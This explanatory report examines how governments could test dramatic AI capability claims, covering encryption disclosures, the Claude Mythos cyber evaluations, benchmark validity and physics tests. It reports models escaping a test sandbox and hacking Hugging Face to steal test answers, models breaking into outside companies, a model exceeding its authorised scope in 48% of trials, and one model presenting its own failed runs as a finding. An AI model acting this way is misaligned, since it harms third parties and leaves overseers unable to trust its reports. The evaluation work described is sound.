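# Government verification and public disclosure of dramatic claims about AI capabilities

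## What would it mean for a government to check claims about AI?

AI companies and their critics often make public claims about AI systems that outsiders cannot check. Government verification would have a public body test these claims and report what it finds. Some versions would also let a government stop the release of a system that proves to be both as powerful as its maker says and unsafe. Verification matters most for dramatic claims. These are public statements that an AI system has an ability, or poses a danger, well beyond what people thought possible, and they would change what people or governments do if true.

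One such claim emerged in stages in the first week of December 2026. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. It gave no details. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He declined to name the algorithms and said the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. On December 5, two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models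 (Anthropic, 2026). They would not publish their methods or the exact dates.

An outside cryptographer could do almost nothing with this. The models were unreleased, and nobody had named the algorithms or said whether the weaknesses slightly weakened some mathematical assumptions or broke the encryption outright. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026), people online responded to the lack of detail with rumours that RSA, a widely used encryption method, had been broken and that banks had days or weeks left. The companies and both governments said there was no immediate threat. They may have had good reasons for secrecy, since details could help an attacker. But the public had only their word, and Whitehouse said "valid" without giving evidence that anyone else could examine.

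### Three separate powers

A government can respond to dramatic claims about AI with up to three powers. It can test a claim, issue a halt order (a binding instruction to delay, restrict or withdraw an AI system), and tell the public that a claim is false. Governments already use these powers one at a time, although people tend to argue for or against them as a package. In this report, a public verifier is any government body, existing or proposed, that tests claims about AI systems and reports what it finds.

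The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models but has no power to block them. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests models that companies submit voluntarily. It now appears on NIST's website as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Testing does not guarantee public disclosure. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That same month, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

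A government can also halt a system without a public test. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its model Fable 5 days after launch, and the company objected that officials had shown almost none of their evidence, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), a Washington Examiner article by the law and AI scholar Gillian Hadfield.

A government can declare a claim false without testing it. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) describes a burst of social media posts in which President Donald Trump called AI risk a hoax one Monday in September 2026.

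Two other bodies combine these powers differently. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, and the Commission can evaluate these models and restrict their sale. The US Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices, so it can pursue a company for making false claims about an AI product, but it has no say over whether the product goes on sale.

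### The vocabulary of testing

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. There is no fixed cutoff for which models count. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power undergo an independent investigation of its abilities before launch, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. A US executive order of the same month instead sets the cutoff using a classified measure of hacking ability, according to Taylor (2026) in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*.

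A model also changes during development, and its developers save versions along the way, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints can share a product name but differ in ability, so an outsider who tests the version on sale may learn little about the version in the company's announcement.

Capability claims are statements about what a system can do, as opposed to how safe it is or what it will do to society. Many are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it described as too good at finding security flaws for general release. Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, against 66.6% for the company's earlier Opus 4.6. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport interpreted the gap as solid, unremarkable progress and warned that developers can tune a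 model to pass a narrow test. These scores don't show whether Mythos could break into a real organisation.

Results also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, software tools, more computing power or further training. Testers can underrate a strong model by eliciting poorly, or overrate a weak one by helping it too much. The dispute over Mythos was partly about this, and it shows that sceptics' claims need checking too. The security researcher Stanislav Fort tried eight cheap, freely available models on a flaw that Mythos had found in the operating system FreeBSD, and all eight detected it. Newport took this as a reason to doubt that Mythos had changed much. A reader commenting on his essay quoted the testers' own report, which said they had given the models the vulnerable piece of code, often with hints, whereas a real search starts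 from an entire codebase. The same reader noted that Newport had counted the experiment twice, once as Fort's and once through another executive who was quoting it.

Safeguards are measures to stop users from getting harmful help from a model that is able to give it. A jailbreak is a way to get past them, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request. Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it can do, while testing it with them on shows what the public could get from it. The second result is usually closer to what a government needs to know before a release.

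### What a test might find

Suppose a company announces that its new model can break into well-defended corporate networks without human help. A public verifier could report any of four findings.

| Finding | In this example | What a government might do next |
|---|---|---|
| True and safe | The model can do it, and its safeguards withstand determined attack | Confirm the ability, let the release go ahead, test again when the model or its safeguards change |
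| True and unsafe | The model can do it, and strangers can get it to | Ask for repairs, limit who has access or issue a halt order; warn the owners of exposed networks |
| False | Good evidence shows that the model cannot do it | Correct the record; refer the company to a consumer or investor regulator if it made sales on the strength of the claim |
| Undetermined | The tester lacked access, time or an adequate test | Publish what is missing, seek access, and neither endorse nor dismiss the claim |

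A halt order would not always help, even where the danger is real. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December were in the underlying mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed", so withdrawing a model would not have removed them. The NSA instead urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to newer encryption.

A verifier should call a claim false, or refuted, only when the evidence contradicts it. A claim is unsupported if the claimant's evidence fails to establish it, and not reproduced if the verifier tested for the ability and did not see it. In either case, the claim could still be true. A model that fails a government test may lack the ability, or the government may have elicited it badly or received a different checkpoint.

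Most findings are partial. Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled humans at such work. A tester might confirm that the flaws exist, dispute how severe some of them are, and have no good way to check the comparison with humans. One researcher Newport cited pointed out that the model's much-publicised attack on the Firefox browser worked only with certain common security features disabled. The attack was still real, but a verdict of "true" or "false" would leave out that condition.

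### What companies know and others do not

The developer holds the model, the unreleased checkpoints and the records of training and testing, and decides which outsiders may see them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the public knows of these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Both authors have a stake in the issue, and Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed private verifiers.

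They overstate the point slightly. According to Taylor, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion into its systems five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, so at least one outsider knew first. Anthropic also failed to notice its own incidents when they happened. Companies know more about their models than anyone else does, but a government that relied on their reports would miss whatever the companies had failed to notice, as well as whatever they did not disclose.

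Outside evaluators depend on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while organisations without such relationships are often refused, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal testing effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs an AI firm, says even the government's team lacked the money and access to work inside the leading companies.

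### Reasons to exaggerate, and reasons to keep quiet

Money is the obvious reason for AI companies to overstate what their systems can do. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary papers for stock market listings, just as they strengthened their warnings about AI systems that could design their own successors. In The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, the AI critic Gary Marcus said their talk of a possible slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing". Warning that a product is dangerous can help advertise it, because the danger implies that the product is powerful.

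A company may also make dramatic claims to influence the rules. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring on regulation that would sideline its competitors. Regulation could plausibly have that effect, since a large company can absorb licensing costs that would put a start-up out of business. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a different complaint in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), that talk of unproven future threats draws attention away from present ones, such as the use of AI in warfare.

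Companies also have reasons to understate what their AI can do. A company that documents a dangerous ability gives regulators a reason to hold the product back, and gives anyone the product later injures a record of what the company knew. Evidence of understatement is harder to find. One example comes from *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, which accompanies a book arguing that the race to build superhuman AI will probably kill everyone. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and several other concerns but left that one out. This is weak evidence that he wanted to escape regulation, because he also asked senators that year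 for a federal licensing scheme.

The same website gives the fullest answer to the charge of fear-mongering. Researchers with no company to promote, including the site's own writers, were warning against the race years before these companies existed, and they warned several of the founders in person. Whether talk of danger raises money has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. Even Daniel Lyons, who opposes government vetting of AI, does not doubt Altman's sincerity about the risks (*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, 2026).

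The early warnings show that nobody invented the fear to sell shares, but they cannot show that a particular claim about a particular model is accurate, because sincere people often misjudge their own products. Motives, good or bad, are a poor guide to accuracy, and testing the model would avoid the need to judge them.

### The case for a public verifier, and the case against

Some claims don't need a government to check them. When an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026, the results included proofs that anyone could download and check by machine in minutes. The gap between what AI systems can do and what others can check, which Taylor calls "verification asymmetry", remains wide in fields such as biotechnology and defence.

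Warnings that nobody has checked can lose their force. After the Mythos announcement, the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman wrote of a "terrifying warning sign", while Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount what AI companies say until someone can verify it independently. Newport's rule is a sensible defence against hype, but if a warning is true, defenders who follow the rule would lose the time it was meant to give them.

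Unchecked boasts do harm too, because people spend money and write laws based on them. US federal agencies are among the largest buyers of AI for logistics, health care and defence, and lawmakers depend on what developers choose to tell them. Outsiders have no general right of access, so supporters of a public verifier want government to create such a right. More than 100 AI experts signed a public letter in September 2026 calling for more independent oversight of the leading companies, according to *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

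Lyons argues that official approval would offer false security, because an AI model can behave in too many ways for any test to certify it as safe, and that the costs of approval would shut out smaller firms. Lyons also argues that companies know their own models best and have reputations to protect, citing Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back without any government telling it to.

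## Which claims can be tested, and how is a claim turned into a test?

Most claims about AI are too vague to test as they stand. When Anthropic said that its model Claude had "graduate-level reasoning capabilities", its evidence was a score on a multiple-choice science exam. A government tester could reproduce the score and still not know whether the claim was true, because nobody had shown that the exam measured reasoning rather than, say, memory.

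In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues adapted a method for this problem from psychometrics, the study of how to measure people's mental abilities. They also wrote *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers published by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

### From a claim to a test

The tester first writes the claim in a form that could turn out to be false, then names the ability it concerns and asks whether that ability can be measured directly. Salaudeen and colleagues call a directly measurable ability, such as accuracy at arithmetic, a criterion. Intelligence and reasoning are constructs, abstract abilities that can be measured only through proxies. Next the tester chooses a measurement, and finally asks whether the measurement supports the claim. The HAI guide describes the same process, but names the ability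 before stating the claim and merges the last two steps.

Most of the difficulty comes at the end, when the tester must show that the result supports the claim. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils. If the claim is only that the system is good at Olympiad problems, the score measures this directly, and the tester has to check that the 20 problems are a fair selection and that the result holds under other conditions. If the claim is that the system can also do the linear algebra exercises in a textbook, the tester must show that Olympiad scores predict scores on those exercises. A claim that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert needs much more evidence, because the tester must first say what mathematical reasoning consists of and how each part would affect a score.

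Psychologists call a worked-out account of this kind a nomological network. The one for human intelligence links scores on an arithmetic test to working memory, scores on a pattern-matching test to fluid reasoning, and both abilities to general intelligence. Nobody has built an equivalent for AI, which is why claims about AI "reasoning" are hard to settle.

Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test score. The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Salaudeen and colleagues use five kinds of validity. Suppose a company claims its chatbot can sort emergency patients by urgency and cites a high score on a written medical exam as evidence.

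- Content validity: does the test cover the relevant cases? An exam with no questions about children does not.
- Criterion validity: does the score match a trusted standard, or predict what happens later? Here the tester might check whether chatbots with higher exam scores agree more often with experienced triage nurses.
- Construct validity: does the test measure the intended ability and nothing else? A chatbot that had memorised published exam questions could score well without any clinical judgment. 
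- External validity: does the result hold in other settings? Exam questions describe symptoms clearly, and frightened patients often don't.
- Consequential validity: what happens when people act on the result? If hospitals cut nursing posts because of the exam score, the test has done harm even if every mark was correct.

The team tried the method on the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A (GPQA), the exam that claims like Anthropic's are based on. It has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with PhDs get only 65% of them right. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general, since the exam leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It is very weak evidence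 of general reasoning.

The team calls these grades subjective, and its judgments aren't entirely consistent. The HAI guide says GPQA generalises to other graduate-level assessments, but the research paper calls this unverified because no one had compared GPQA with other multiple-choice science tests. A public verifier that used the method would have to publish its reasons along with its grades so that readers could catch inconsistencies like this.

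### Sorting claims by how to check them

A tester can use the method to judge how much a piece of evidence shows. How much a public verifier could settle also depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | Can a public verifier settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| A product that proves itself | "Our model disproved this conjecture" | Yes, as to correctness; whether the result is new, and how much humans helped, need separate checks |
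| A success rate | "It completes 90% of these tasks" | Yes, for the stated tasks and conditions |
| A comparison | "It outperforms doctors" or "it beats every rival" | Yes, once the claimant names the measure and the comparison group |
| A danger | "It could help a novice make a weapon" | In part: the ability, but rarely the eventual harm |
| A safety assurance | "It will not exceed its instructions" | One failure refutes it; no number of successes proves it |
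| A forecast | "It will replace most programmers by 2030" | Not before the date, though a verifier can check the evidence offered now |
| An undefined label | "This is AGI" | No, until the claimant substitutes something measurable |

Mathematicians can check a proof or a counterexample without access to the model that produced it. Even so, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, withdrew an announcement he made in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open for decades. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems, had replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers that Bloom had missed.

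In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which says that the number of pairs of points in a plane lying exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the disproof. Bloom wrote *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) with Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and others.

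The solutions GPT-5 found in October were real, and finding them was useful, but OpenAI was wrong to claim they were new. It had relied on a label on a website. Checking novelty takes people who know the literature, and in both cases they did the work without any government asking them to. Even a correct and new proof is poor evidence of how often a model succeeds, because a company can publish its one success and leave out a thousand failures.

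Comparisons with rivals depend heavily on the choice of measure. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A verifier could confirm either ranking, but "most intelligent" doesn't specify which measure to use.

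Testing a claim that compares AI with humans requires actual human work to compare against. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI system's output on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best system matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

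A claim that a model is dangerous usually combines several smaller claims, which testers have to separate. Government testers, for example, split Anthropic's claim about Mythos into two abilities. Testers can find out whether a model gives correct instructions for something harmful, but not whether anyone would then carry out an attack, because that depends on materials, skill, motive and the victims' defences, which no test of the model covers.

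Safety assurances are even harder to confirm. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This result is specific enough for an outsider with access to repeat, but it would be far from sufficient to show that Astra stays within its authorised scope in other situations. A verifier would first want to know whether OpenAI had also run Astra without safeguards, since otherwise the two figures are not comparable.

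A forecast can be tested if it comes with a date and a test. In February, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand his own work to AI models. They failed every task, but he predicted that they would no longer fail by the end of the decade. Epoch has since turned his experiment into a standing set of tasks, so people will be able to check his prediction. A public verifier could ask companies to include a date and a test in their own forecasts.

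Labels such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) are the hardest claims to test. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Two months later the business school professor Ethan Mollick called a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). The two may not disagree about what the models can do. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, noted that AGI had no agreed scientific definition. A government that ruled on whether a model is AGI would therefore mostly be choosing a definition. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that such terms get their meaning from a theory that ties them to other abilities and to observable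 results, but concedes that building one for something as complex as reasoning is the main challenge. Until such a theory exists, a verifier can only ask the claimant which abilities the label stands for and test those.

### An example: "this model works at the level of an expert physicist"

This claim compares AI with humans on a construct, expertise. In the autumn of 2026, two groups of physicists published relevant tests of GPT-6 Astra, both using OpenAI's Codex software. The model succeeded 98% of the time in one and 23% in the other.

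The higher figure comes from Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*. They asked specialists for unpublished problems from current theoretical physics, each with an answer that a model could neither guess nor look up. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. In one, the model had to redo an existing five-dimensional calculation about black holes in four dimensions and solve the resulting equations numerically. Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right with web access, at an average cost of under $3, and 46 without it.

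The group ran each model only once. It marked only final answers, so a model could in principle have reached a right answer by faulty reasoning. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their own solutions, and the group could not rule out that answers had leaked. The group also marked several more of Astra's answers wrong at first, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

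This strongly supports the narrow claim that Astra is about as accurate as a specialist on well-defined calculations in theoretical physics. The small drop without web access suggests that Astra has memorised much of the literature. That would matter for a claim about reasoning, but it hardly matters here, because someone who needs the calculation done will not mind where the formulas came from.

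Chandra and colleagues point out that in physics research, a calculation with a checkable answer comes late, after someone has built a theory, picked a question worth asking and turned it into a solvable problem. In their experience, current models are poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. They acknowledge that they have no numbers for this and that other researchers may have found otherwise.

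*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested more of a physicist's job. Forty-two physicists turned their own research projects into 56 tasks. For each task, the model received a brief like one a laboratory head might give at the start of a project, and had up to ten hours to produce numerical results and a paper. To pass, it had to get the numbers right and meet every essential requirement that the task's author had set for the research. Another AI model judged whether it met those requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of 168 attempts, or 27.4%. GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2% of its attempts, although it got the numbers right in 39.3% of them.

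The physicists then read attempts that Astra had made at a slightly lower setting. The model seldom failed because it lacked physics knowledge. They saw a lack of rigour in 48% of the failures, as when the model checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. They saw poor intuition in 34%, such as missing the main source of error in an experiment. They also found that nine of the 168 attempts had been wrongly marked as failures.

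The models may not yet be at expert level, but the test cannot establish this because no human physicist attempted the tasks under the same conditions. The original projects took their authors about 270 days on average, and an expert from a neighbouring field, given ten hours, might pass fewer than a quarter of the tasks. The papers from those projects, where available to grade, scored 96.2% on the written criteria. This is reassuring about the criteria, but the papers were not written under the test's time limit.

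Epoch AI came closer to testing the broad claim when it tried models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the group's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The top models averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work they produced. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, and presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

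In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer ones. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index.

Epoch's design could be used to test the broad claim, though its scores are not evidence about physicists because Epoch is not a physics department. The test would start from a list of what expert physicists spend their time on, including choosing problems and abandoning them. People who referee papers or hire physicists would set the pass mark and judge the work without knowing who or what produced it. Human experts would attempt the same tasks with the same time and tools, and some of the tasks would have to last for weeks.

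Nobody has run such a test. On the evidence so far, a public verifier should call the narrow claim true and the broad one unsupported, but not refuted. Chandra and colleagues wrote in October that AI agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, but Mowshowitz reported that by mid-November Fable 5.2, which neither group of physicists had tested, had solved two open problems in the field. Like the unit distance disproof, these are single successes, and they don't show how often the model would succeed at the rest of the job.

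### Which claims deserve public money?

A full test of the physicist claim would take months of experts' time, and no government could do this for every claim. A government could choose which claims to test by four criteria: how large the consequences would be if the claim were true, how many people or institutions would act on it, whether it is specific enough to test, and whether anyone else can check it. The table shows how these criteria apply to claims described so far.

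| Claim | Consequence if true | Reach | Specific? | Can others check? | Public test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Small | Mainly mathematicians | Yes | Yes, within days | No |
| A model on sale works like an expert physicist | Moderate | Universities, research funders | Only once someone narrows it | Yes | No, though a grant to outside testers might help |
| AI models found weaknesses in internet cryptography | Very large | Almost everyone | Not in public | No | Yes |
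| GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope | Large | Anyone who gives it access to their systems | Yes, for OpenAI's own test | In part | Yes |
| AGI is here | Unclear | Very wide | No | No | No; ask what it means |

The choices look sensible, but two of the criteria need amending. If only specific claims are tested, a company could avoid testing by keeping its claims vague. A verifier should therefore be able to ask the company for a testable version of any claim that scores highly on the other criteria, and to report publicly if the company declines.

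The first criterion also works badly for reassurances. The claim that no current model can help a novice make a dangerous virus matters little if it is true, but a great deal if it is false and a government has believed it. A better criterion is how serious the consequences of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a claim would be, which would bring sceptics' claims into scope along with companies'.

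Salaudeen and colleagues recommend independent replication for claims with serious consequences, such as a model's fitness for medical triage, and lighter evidence for claims with minor ones, such as skill at puzzle games. They also advise decision-makers to set the level of risk they will accept before they look at the results. This makes it harder to change the standard afterwards to get the answer they prefer.

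A lawyer might object that none of this could go into a statute, because "dramatic" has no legal meaning. Whether a claim is dramatic depends on what people thought possible, and in AI that changes within months. A claim to have solved a famous open problem was dramatic in 2025 but fairly common by late 2026. A company facing duties or penalties for dramatic claims could not know in advance which statements counted, and courts would take years to decide.

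The objection is valid for a law of that kind, but a verifier can choose what to test without such a law. Parliament or Congress could give it discretion and require it to publish its criteria and explain each choice. A government could still keep choosing to test companies it disliked, though the published reasons would make this favouritism easier to spot.

Where the law does impose duties, they could depend on how a claim affects decisions, regardless of how surprising it is. The US Federal Trade Commission already asks whether a misleading statement is "material", meaning likely to affect a consumer's choice about a product. American securities law has a similar test based on what a reasonable investor would find important. Neither test is precise, but decades of cases have given companies a fair idea of what each covers.

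Legislators could also tie duties to a measured property of the model instead of to claims about it, as in Amodei's proposal for a threshold based on computing power. Numerical thresholds are easier to enforce than verbal descriptions, but they again raise the question of whether the measure is valid. The EU's AI Act lists benchmark results among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk and so carry extra obligations. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that if those benchmarks don't track the risk, the classification could become meaningless and give a false sense of security.

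## What happened when governments tested recent AI claims?

The fullest public record of a government testing a dramatic claim about AI concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, but kept from general release. AISI tested two versions of the model that spring. By June, security firms, software maintainers and independent researchers had added enough evidence to judge most parts of the claim.

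### Anthropic's claim and the sceptics' answer

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), made several claims that people later argued over as if they were one. Anthropic wrote that Mythos had found thousands of severe flaws, nearly all without human steering, and could turn many of them into working attacks. It also compared Mythos with skilled humans and called its abilities at finding and exploiting flaws a "leap".

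Some of this was easy to check. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had lasted 16 years in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Several flaws in Linux together let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The maintainers had already repaired all of these, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical details. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It reveals nothing about the contents, but once the document is published, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

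Outsiders could not check how often Mythos succeeded, what the search cost or whether an older model would have found the same flaws. Anthropic gave the model and up to $100 million in free usage to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Almost everyone else had to rely on the announcement to judge the model.

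Most sceptics accepted that the flaws were real but doubted that Mythos was a leap over earlier models. Newport noted that Anthropic had made much the same claims about its earlier model Opus 4.6, which had found over 500 previously unknown flaws, some decades old. He quoted the security researcher Bruce Schneier: "You don't need Mythos to find the vulnerabilities they found." Newport thought Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do well on a few benchmarks. The sceptics' best evidence was Fort's experiment with cheap models, but his team had given those models the faulty piece of code.

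### AISI's first test

AISI had access to Mythos before the launch and published its results later in April. AISI used two kinds of test, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

AISI tested Mythos on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The tasks have four levels, from ones suited to technical people with no security training up to expert level. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and they are a rough measure of how much work it does. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens at the two easier levels and 50 million at the two harder ones, and averaged the results of five attempts. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

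Each of these tasks tests a skill in isolation. A real attack on a company takes dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also built simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens in each. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

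These averages imply that Mythos averaged about 18 steps in the seven attempts it failed, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. Most of the difference between the models came from the three attempts in which Mythos completed every step. Those three matter most to a defender because an attacker can try again after a failure.

Mythos did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

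AISI qualified its results. It had told the model to attack and given it a foothold in the network. The ranges had no human defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It also expected that a bigger token budget would have improved the scores, because performance was still rising at the limit.

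The test had some effect on policy, even though AISI has no power over releases. In the same week, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, published an open letter urging company boards to treat cybersecurity as a "board-level priority", according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI advised installing security updates, controlling who has access and keeping good logs. This advice is sound whether or not Mythos can beat strong defences, so the government did not need to settle that question first.

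### The same name, a stronger model

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
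| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Each figure is based on only ten attempts, so the true success rate could be much higher or lower. The first completions of "Cooling Tower" are harder to attribute to luck, because no other model had completed it.

According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic's partners had been using the newer checkpoint, which they received on April 7. AISI's first report therefore described a weaker model than the one Apple and Google were already using, and readers could not tell because both versions had the same name.

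This caused much of the argument that followed. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of security benchmarks, and that OpenAI had launched it without catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some of these comparisons used the earlier Mythos checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used the newer checkpoint, but on benchmarks so easy that both models scored close to the maximum, which hid any gap between them.

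AISI had the same trouble with its own tasks. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not determine by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time, even with the lower token limit of 2.5 million. AISI would not say whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

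### Exploiting flaws and finding them

In June, Epoch AI collected all the public evidence it could find and assessed separately the two abilities that Anthropic had claimed together. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of the ability to exploit flaws. On that index, the newer Mythos checkpoint was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI thought the conclusion also held for Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor that Anthropic soon suspended on US government orders.

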